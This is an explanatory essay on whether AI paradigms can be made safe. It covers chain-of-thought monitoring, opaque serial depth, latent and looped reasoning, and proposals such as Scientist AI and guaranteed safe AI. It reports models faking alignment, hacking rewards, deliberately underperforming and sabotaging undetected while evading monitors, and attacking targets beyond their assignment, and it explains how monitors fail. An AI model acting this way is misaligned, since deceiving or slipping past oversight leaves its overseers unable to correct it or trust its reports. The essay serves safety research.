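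The first people to reply to Ruthenis accepted that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about far more powerful systems. But one reader thought "nearly no data" was overstated, because researchers can learn more from careful experiments on models with deliberately introduced faults than from watching ChatGPT. The same reader said AI could matter without being smarter than people, because a well-aligned system with human abilities, running cheaply at 100 times human speed, could do more safety research in a year than people have done so far. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but he stood by the narrower claim that what happens inside today's models doesn't necessarily include everything that would happen inside an AGI.

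Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the paradigms are less separate than Byrnes does. He regards language models and MuZero, the game-playing program that learned without human examples, as two kinds of machine learning, and he expects methods such as feedback training and studying models' internal workings to carry over from one to the other. If something like MuZero does become the dominant approach, he thinks it will probably happen gradually, with language models as components, so researchers would have weaker versions to study first. Another of Byrnes's readers hoped that language models trained with increasing amounts of RL could serve as these weaker versions, but worried that the methods might fail at the last step, when all the dangerous abilities came together for the first time.

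Some of this evidence should transfer to other paradigms better than the rest. Claude's friendly manner is almost no evidence of how an agent that never learned from human text would behave. The permission that reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment probably wouldn't help with such an agent either, because it relied on the model having learned what cheating means to people. But cheating on the score is much the same problem in every paradigm that uses reward. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game with no human examples. It got a higher score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race. In 2025, o3 tampered with a timer for a similar reason.

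Researchers can use a probe to look for any pattern in the internal vectors of any neural network. But they find the patterns in language models partly by feeding the models text whose meaning is already clear. Finding patterns would be harder in an agent that had invented its own concepts.

Researchers could test Byrnes's main claim more directly by saving copies of one network at several points during pretraining and training each copy by RL until all were equally good at a set of programming tasks. They could then compare how often the copies cheated or hid what they had done. If Byrnes is right, the copies pretrained on the smallest amount of human text should do so most often. The earliest copies might never learn the tasks, though, because RL needs an occasional success to reinforce.

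## Does it matter whether an AI reasons in words?

Anthropic's researchers discovered from their cheating model's written reasoning that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also relied on what the agents had written. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. World models and brain-like AGI would do most of their reasoning in vectors, which would remove this written record. Language models could lose it too, if developers let them reason in vectors for longer or if the models get good enough to need less writing.

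### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer with 60 layers processes each token in 60 stages. At layer 20, the vector for a token can draw on what layer 19 computed for that token and for earlier ones, but not on anything from a higher layer. Information can therefore move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but the top layer's result can reach the bottom layer only if the model picks a token and that token is fed in as the next input.

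Suppose a model has to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a very large number, and repeat this 500 times. No one knows how to skip any of the rounds without knowing the factors of the large number. Even if each layer could do a whole round, a 60-layer model could do only 60 rounds in one pass. If it writes down the intermediate result, it can start again from the bottom layer and continue for as long as necessary.

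*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this limit to results in the theory of computation. If some widely believed conjectures hold, certain problems, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty, can't be solved in a few successive steps, however much work happens in parallel. This is encouraging for overseers, because a model that needs a long plan to cause harm would probably have to write some of it down. But the limit applies only to steps that depend on each other, so a model can still recall a fact or recognise a familiar situation without writing anything.

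Text also limits how much information each token can carry. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold 131,072. Developers therefore have a reason to look for alternatives to reasoning in text.

### Coconut, loops and diffusion

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta presented in 2024, feeds the vector from the model's last layer straight back into the first instead of choosing a token at every step. After a number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. Training adjusts the vectors to whatever helps the later steps, so nothing keeps their meaning close to human language.

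Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small, old model. With Coconut, the model solved 34% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43% with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. On logic puzzles with many possible paths, it solved 97% with Coconut, compared with 77.5% with written reasoning, and needed less than a third as many steps. They suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one.

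Newer methods have come closer to matching written reasoning in mathematics. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested two of them on a language model with a billion weights. In CODI, the model learns to reason in vectors by copying its own written reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a small decoder that learns to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces.

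| Reasoning | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Vectors (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

Vectors beat writing on the common-sense questions, but answering immediately beat both, so those results say little about which kind of reasoning is better.

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With *T* loops, its effective depth is

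fixed layers + *T* × looped layers

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. The saving depends on the comparison, though. Running 2.6 billion weights four times takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as running 10.4 billion once, so the surest saving is in memory. Ouro's reasoning models compute for longer before each token, but they still write a chain of thought. Kahn describes the final answer as the only text a looped model produces, which would be true only if the model did all its reasoning in loops.

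Diffusion language models generate text in rounds, filling in many tokens each time. In some designs, only tokens pass from one round to the next. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes on vectors, so it can continue a calculation across rounds without writing it out.

### Opaque serial depth

To compare such designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a token of its chain of thought. They break the network into operations with at most two inputs and count the operations on the longest path. Multiplying two numbers adds one operation to the path. Adding up *n* numbers adds log₂ *n*, rounded up, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

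In a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, the first hidden layer takes two steps, multiplying and then applying a simple function. The second takes four steps, with one multiplication, two rounds of addition and the function again. The output takes three steps, with one multiplication and two rounds of addition. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the larger model has 27 times as many weights but is only 2.6 times as deep. These figures are upper limits, since there could be a shorter way to do the same computation.

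The result depends on which steps count as interpretable. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule based on how the developers built the model. A token counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developers must not have added vectors or new tokens that had no meaning in that material, or changed the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data. A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, and Redwood wants companies to publish the result. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly

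*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the hidden size (the length of each token's vector) and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. With 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The table shows what happens to this number if the developers change one thing.

| Change | Depth |
|---|---|
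| None | 5,160 |
| 1,000 more tokens of written reasoning | About 5,160 |
| Hidden size doubled | 5,400 |
| 16 times as much text | 5,400 |
| All layers looped four times | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 5,160,000 |

Ordinary scaling hardly changes a model's depth unless it adds layers. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would reach about 300 times that depth.

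Redwood Research has also applied the measure to designs that may matter for continual learning. An agent that stores memories as vectors and reads them back has a longer opaque path than one that keeps notes in text. Changing the weights during a task also lengthens the path, because it can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom. Training on the agent's experience between tasks doesn't count, since Redwood treats that as a separate process. By this measure, a planner like the one Yann LeCun wants would score high if it imagined a long series of states, each computed from the last, without putting any of them into words.

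### What the measure misses

Depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, but not how well the model uses it. Researchers have trained models to do several steps in a single pass that they previously wrote out, which hides more of the reasoning without changing the depth. Depth also stays the same if RL turns a chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a number that companies can calculate before training.

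The measure can also give scores that are too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it does some long sequences of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues call a flaw in their definition. The measure is also of little use for groups of models that are already very deep. If such models exchanged vectors instead of text, the score might hardly change, though overseers could no longer read the messages. A shallow model trained on the output of a much deeper one could also have some of the deeper model's dangers without its depth.

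### Words can mislead too

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In most cases, the reasoning would have misled a reader about where the answer came from.

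However, these hints were easy to use, so the models had no need to write about them. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it. Text that only justifies an answer can leave out the real cause, but text that the model needs for the computation has to contain at least some of the intermediate results. This is the best argument for limiting opaque depth. A shallow model can still leave out simple things, but it should have more trouble leaving out a long calculation.

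### Are models that reason in vectors harder to monitor?

Three recent studies tested whether hidden computation makes a model harder to monitor, and none found that it always does. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) varied the number of loops in the Ouro models. In five of the eight tasks, the user suggested the correct answer, and a second model read the chain of thought to judge whether Ouro had relied on the suggestion.

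The score accounts for the chance that a model would have found the right answer without the suggestion. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time without the suggestion and 80% with it. Then at least half of its successes with the suggestion are due to it. If the monitor detects reliance in 30% of all successes with the suggestion, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

The researchers also ran stress tests in which they instructed the model to conceal what it had relied on. In these tests, the smaller Ouro model became much harder to monitor on three of the tasks when the number of loops rose from four to eight:

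| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The model's accuracy mostly held up with more loops, so the drop doesn't seem to come from the model getting worse at the tasks. But the model normally runs four loops, and one trained with eight from the start might behave differently. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor. That comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differed in their training data and methods.

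Ferreira and colleagues compared written reasoning with reasoning in vectors more directly. They gave their models the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and counted a model as relying on this hint if it changed its answer to match. They had first trained the models to use such hints, because some models otherwise ignored them. They then tested whether several kinds of monitor could detect the reliance.

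In mathematics, monitors did well when they could read the written steps, because a calculation that leads to 60 doesn't fit an answer of 1,020 taken from the user. Mismatches are harder to see on the common-sense questions, where many different explanations can support the same answer. The most consistent monitor was a probe that read the model's internal vectors while it gave its answer, without reading any of the reasoning. It worked for both written and latent reasoning. The researchers also translated the latent steps into text and trained monitors on it, which matched the probe in mathematics but not on the common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the overseer's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words.

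This is encouraging for overseeing latent reasoners, but the probe was trained on labelled examples of the behaviour it was looking for, whereas an overseer who reads a chain of thought can notice a plan nobody expected. The models were also tiny and solved problems that take only a few steps, so the result doesn't show what a probe would find in a thousand steps of latent reasoning.

The third study, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model. DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if the vectors it passes between rounds are treated as opaque, but 1.1 times if they are treated as interpretable. In the study's tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. A high depth score can therefore be a false alarm when researchers understand the vectors. Redwood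 Research thinks this kind of work is worth doing, but doubts that it can fully replace written reasoning and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

### How much can a model do without writing?

If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, monitoring its chain of thought may miss important reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, asked models to answer mathematics problems immediately and calculated their time horizons as METR does for software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, and this horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the growth rate is more reliable than the 3.5 minutes.

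METR put the same model's horizon at 320 minutes when it could reason in writing and use tools, about 90 times its horizon without writing, although the tasks were different. So at the end of 2025, models still depended heavily on writing for long tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon without writing would reach about an hour by the end of 2028, which is probably enough for many of the decisions an overseer would want to see explained.

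GPT-6 Astra may already be well ahead of that. On the provider's harness, it did almost as well at ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning switched off, though it could still work from its notes and past moves. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda showing that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

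When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

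OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to change its reasoning in a specified way. For reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A high figure is bad because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead.

OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol, because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 programming tasks. But if those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the difference could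 be due to Astra writing down less evidence of misbehaviour.

The written reasoning was still useful in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment in a simulated network. Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, and Financial Express reports that the model's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits before exceeding them.

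### Is Astra's architecture to blame?

Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses looped layers. Greenblatt responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about rival companies copying the technique and taking it further.

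OpenAI has not published the design. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said its current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and his colleagues said they had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treats the change in architecture as established, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still called it a rumour a few days after the release.

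The idea that this change made Astra harder to monitor is a conjecture. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If Sol had 70% of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice as much as GPT-4, then Astra is almost three times as deep as Sol. They consider it plausible that greater depth contributed significantly to the difficulty, but say the cause is unclear. A rival explanation is that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so have less to write down.

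The figures for control give some support to the second view. The rate rose almost tenfold between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but the reports about loops concern only Astra, which came later. If loops were first used in Astra, they can't explain that increase. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI hasn't published Sol's design either.

OpenAI has since studied the causes itself in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November with Pachocki among its authors. OpenAI reports that some changes to the architecture do improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity. RL and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder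 to monitor as they become more intelligent.

The newest release fits that forecast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some cases. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about whether its models would remain legible. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information and denies that their safety concerns played any part, while the three dispute its account.

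If OpenAI's November findings hold for its largest models, a ban on loops and latent reasoning would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so even a standard transformer should need to write out less of its reasoning as it improves. Latent reasoning is a much larger threat, though, because it could give a model millions of opaque steps, while better pretraining lets it do more with a few thousand.

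## Can a paradigm be designed to be safe?

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a dangerous plan, but only after developers have built a model that makes such plans. Four research programmes try to prevent the problem earlier. Yoshua Bengio wants AI that predicts without having goals, and David Dalrymple wants a mathematical guarantee that covers whatever the AI does. Yann LeCun wants planners with fixed limits, and Steven Byrnes wants to find out how to make a brain-like AGI care about people.

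### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 (Time, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Its main project is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates explanations for the data, and an inference machine combines them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The paper argues that an agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to be dangerous. A Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities, and its training would give it no goals. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and companies could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's harmful actions.

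Language models pick up goals partly by imitating people who have them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding this by relabelling the training text. If an author wrote that compound C cures headaches, the predictor would read "author A claimed that compound C cures headaches", which is true even if the compound doesn't work. The predictor would have to estimate separately, from all the evidence, how likely the compound is to work. Similarly, it would treat a character's plea not to be switched off as evidence about that character instead of imitating it.

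Even rewarding a system for accuracy could give it a goal. Suppose the system has to estimate the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the risk is 5%, but if it publishes 99%, they withdraw their money and the risk becomes 99%. Both forecasts are correct, but the second leaves less uncertainty, so it gets a better score on average. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank runs. Bengio's team would train only on a fixed dataset, so no forecast could improve its own score by changing the world. Separate, human-readable code would choose between the two correct forecasts by a stated rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

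### One veto decision

Suppose an agent asks to install an update on the computers that run a water plant, and the operator will accept at most a 5% chance of serious harm. The guardrail has three theories about the update:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| It clashes with an old controller | 9% | 20% | 0.0180 |
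| It contains an attacker's code | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The products add up to 0.0279, so the average risk is 2.8% and a simple guardrail would allow the update. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious rule. The guardrail uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is the second theory, whose estimate is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the update. Always using the most alarming theory would block almost everything, because some far-fetched theory can make nearly any action look dangerous.

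They prove that this rule eventually stops underestimating the risk if the observations are independent and the true theory is among the candidates. The operator can't learn from the proof when there is enough data. If the update did contain an attacker's code, the veto would be right, but the 20% risk estimate would still be far too low.

The 2026 design compares acting with doing nothing. It blocks an action if

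ln(odds of harm after acting ÷ odds of harm after not acting) ≥ α

If the plant has a 0.5% risk of the same harm without the update, installing it raises the odds from 0.0050 to 0.0287, a factor of 5.7. The natural logarithm of 5.7 is 1.74, so a guardrail with α = 1 would also block the update.

Small risks can still accumulate. A hundred actions that each add 0.05 to the log-odds would all pass this test, but if the increases add up, they would multiply the odds by 148 and turn a 0.1% risk into 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions.

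### How strong is the case for Scientist AI?

Their safety argument is that a predictor could cause a complicated disaster only by giving false reassurance many times in a coordinated way. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of possible predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The theorem itself is more general:

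*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The team expects *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after anyone uses it.

The tiny number depends on the mistakes being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. If one predictor in a thousand wrongly believed that flattery never hurts anyone, that belief could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and *R* would be at least one in a thousand. The team says that neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small. Nobody has made the measurements needed to apply the theorem.

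The 2026 paper reports no trained system. It sets requirements for the relabelling step but gives no finished algorithm. It argues that relabelling removes no information, but it doesn't test whether such a predictor can match a language model's abilities. LawZero started with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

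He also said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. But if the filter is just as capable as the untrusted AI and costs about as much to run, there may be little reason to use the untrusted AI at all.

Bengio's team could reply that although a predictor answers only one question at a time, ordinary code can use it to do a project that takes weeks, as an agent would. The code would repeatedly query the predictor for the most helpful next step and carry out that step. The goal would then be written in code that people can read. This answers the charge of uselessness well, but the result is an agent. The theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, and someone could just as easily write the code to maximise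 profit.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024. It combines a world model with a safety specification, which defines unacceptable results, and a verifier, which checks that the AI can't cause them or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a similar programme, Safeguarded AI, and put Dalrymple in charge.

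A reservoir shows how the parts fit together. Let *x* be the water level, *u* the change an AI makes by opening or closing gates, and *w* the change due to rain and evaporation. The world model is

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *x* + *u* + *w*, with *w* between −2 and 2

The specification is that the level always stays between 0 and 100. Suppose a simple program rejects any *u* that would put *x* + *u* outside the range from 2 to 98, and that the gates can always reach this range. Then the next level must be between 0 and 100 in any weather the model allows. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so the guarantee has no time limit. The guarantee holds however the AI chooses *u*, even if the AI is a huge neural network that nobody understands.

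If rain can exceed the limit, the verifier can instead bound the probability of a violation. If *w* falls outside its range in at most one hour in 10,000, the chance of a violation over 1,000 hours is at most 10%. But if the climate has changed and such hours are ten times as common, that bound is wrong, and checking the proof would not reveal the error.

Engineers already have guarantees of this kind for narrow systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, and the rules for a safe response were precise. Nobody has published a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose agent that deals with people.

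The verifier is probably the easiest of the three parts to obtain, since AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. The specification is much harder. Bengio and colleagues think a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. Developers can make the task easier by listing a few disasters to rule out, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

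The world model is the hardest part, because limiting it to a short list of disasters doesn't make it much simpler. An agent could help release a virus by persuading a technician, bribing a supplier or publishing a method, so the model has to predict how people will respond. Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that any guardrail for general AI needs a model of people's minds and society as well as physics.

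Worden also thinks the model must consist of conventional software, because engineers can't prove useful general facts about a large neural network. He compares one to a calculator that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, where a hundred correct answers would give us little reason to trust the next. That is too pessimistic about testing in general, because if a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one similar case in a thousand. But an agent under pressure to succeed doesn't choose its actions at random, and it may find the cases where the model is wrong. If Worden is right, someone would have to write a model of society by hand, and expert systems failed at much smaller tasks.

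One answer is to use many world models and trust the cautious ones, as in the veto example. Another is to use guaranteed systems only where good models exist, such as for electricity grids. Both make the guarantee more believable, but the first blocks more of the useful actions and the second leaves out most of the work powerful AI could do.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun would build guardrails into his JEPA-based planners. For a sequence of actions *a* with predicted results *s*(*a*), the planner would

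minimise *T*(*s*(*a*)) while keeping every *G*ᵢ(*s*(*a*)) ≤ *L*ᵢ

*T* measures how far the results are from completing the task, each *G*ᵢ measures a kind of danger, and *L*ᵢ is the most of it the designers will allow. The designers would fix these guardrails, and the AI couldn't change them through learning. LeCun thinks this would be safer than training a language model to refuse harmful requests, because the planner would reject any plan it predicted would break a limit.

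A fixed limit works better than a penalty. Suppose a robot can carry a knife across a kitchen in 10 seconds by passing close to a child, or in 14 seconds by going round. If the designers add a 3-second penalty for passing close, the dangerous route scores 13, which still beats 14, so the planner chooses it. If they forbid the robot to come within a metre of the child, it has to take the longer route.

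But both the guardrails and the world model can be wrong. The rule about the child doesn't cover a knife left on the edge of a table, and the world model may wrongly predict that the child will stand still. Planning makes such errors worse, because the planner searches for the plan with the best score. If 400 of V-JEPA 2's 800 candidate plans in a round broke a limit and the model missed 1% of violations, about four would get through. If breaking the limit saves time, the planner will tend to choose one of them.

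LeCun expects engineers to correct such faults gradually, as they did with jet engines. That plan is reasonable for kitchen robots, whose mistakes are visible and mostly local, but less convincing for a planner that can deceive its engineers or do irreversible damage the first time a guardrail fails. The V-JEPA 2 robots aren't evidence either way, since their planner had no such guardrails. LeCun's planners would also reason in vectors, so each guardrail would have to detect danger in a representation that the system had learned for itself.

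### Rewarding kindness for its own sake

Byrnes expects reward-trained agents to be ruthless by default, so in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he asks what reward function and training environment would make a brain-like AGI care whether people live or die.

A numerical example shows how real kindness differs from strategic kindness. Suppose helping someone reduces an agent's reward by 0.3 and praise increases it by 1. If the chance that anyone notices is *p*, helping changes the agent's expected reward by *p* − 0.3, so the agent stops helping when *p* falls below 30%. If the agent instead gets 1 for believing that the person is better off, helping increases its reward by 0.7 whether or not anyone is watching.

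Writing the second reward function is much harder. A microphone can detect praise, but a belief about someone's welfare is an unlabelled pattern in a world model that the agent built by itself. Human brains evidently manage something like this. Byrnes's rough hypothesis is that circuits that learn to predict our own pain also respond when we think about somebody else's. Nobody has turned this into a working reward function, and *Foom & Doom 2* calls the problem unsolved. Researchers can test ideas on small agents, but they can't test them decisively until someone builds a brain-like AGI, so they may not discover a mistake until that late stage.

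Byrnes thinks inspecting the agent's motives would help only a little, because its world model might have millions of entries that would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to examine them would fall behind one that let it run.

Copying human kindness might also be too modest a goal. People with normal social instincts have started wars and kept slaves, and an AGI could have far more power than any of them. Programmers could try to leave out spite and the desire for status. Even an AGI only as kind as an ordinary person would be much better than a ruthless one. A kind AGI would have a reason to stay kind, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children. But an AGI whose kindness was slightly flawed would have the same reason to resist correction.

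### What would developers have to give up?

| Proposal | Main loss | Autonomy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a replacement for agents | Training on the results of its own actions | Very little |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Computing power, time and some harmless actions | Most |
| Guaranteed safe AI | All work for which there is no reliable world model | Full, but only inside the model's limits |
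| Objective-driven AI | Plans that break a limit, including some good ones | Most |
| Reward design for kindness | Time for research before anyone builds the AGI | Full |

The more actions a guardrail checks, the more it disrupts harmless work and the more computing it uses. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and a task takes 200 actions, only 13% of tasks will finish without an interruption. If it checks just the five riskiest actions, 95% will. But someone has to identify those five in advance, and dangerous projects can consist of steps that look harmless individually. Running a guardrail as large as the agent on every action would also roughly double the computing bill.

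Developers would give up far more by replacing agents with a Scientist AI, because they couldn't train it with rewards for getting things done in the world, which is how they now improve their agents. Byrnes argues that it is hard to get things done without wanting them done, so an AGI with no preferences about the future would achieve little and lose to a competing AGI that had them. His claim seems too strong for scientific questions, where a good prediction can be very valuable by itself. It is much more plausible for running a business or defending a computer network, where the work consists of acting quickly.

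A company might refuse even a cheap safety measure that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a safer design lowers its profit by $2 billion, and the ordinary design has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should want the safer design. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would choose the ordinary design even without a competitor, and competition would make the $2 billion harder to give up.

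Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio admitted to Fortune that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. Companies do accept some losses for safety. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found specific faults, but that was only one release. A company that adopted a slower paradigm would be accepting a lasting disadvantage to avoid faults that nobody had yet seen.

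The guardrail version of Scientist AI therefore has the best chance of adoption. A company could add it to the agents it already sells, and customers might pay for fewer accidents. Guaranteed systems could succeed in fields such as aviation, where regulators already demand evidence of safety from every competitor. Byrnes's programme would require the least sacrifice if it worked, because a kind AGI could be as capable and independent as a ruthless one. But it is the furthest from a design that anyone could build.

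## Can the choice of paradigm be steered?

Few companies will accept a slower or more expensive paradigm while their competitors use a faster one. People who want a safer paradigm to win therefore have to influence what the whole field builds, or at least what it builds first.

### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some developers would evade a ban. But people can affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order, for instance by developing vaccines before biological weapons become easy to make.

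The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if somebody eventually builds them all. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the protection against it in seven, and each unprotected year carries a 10% risk of disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Delaying the dangerous technology by a year, or getting the protection a year sooner, would lower it to 10%.

The strategy works only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues (*Risk-sensitive innovation*, 2024) think both are sometimes possible and cite low-emission energy as a success. Nielsen (*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024) is less sure that anyone can tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield protects a country but could also make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own paper recommended developing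 superintelligence early because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now count that work as protective.

Safety rankings of AI paradigms can go out of date even faster. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made their case for language agents in 2023, and within two years developers were training those agents much more heavily on reward.

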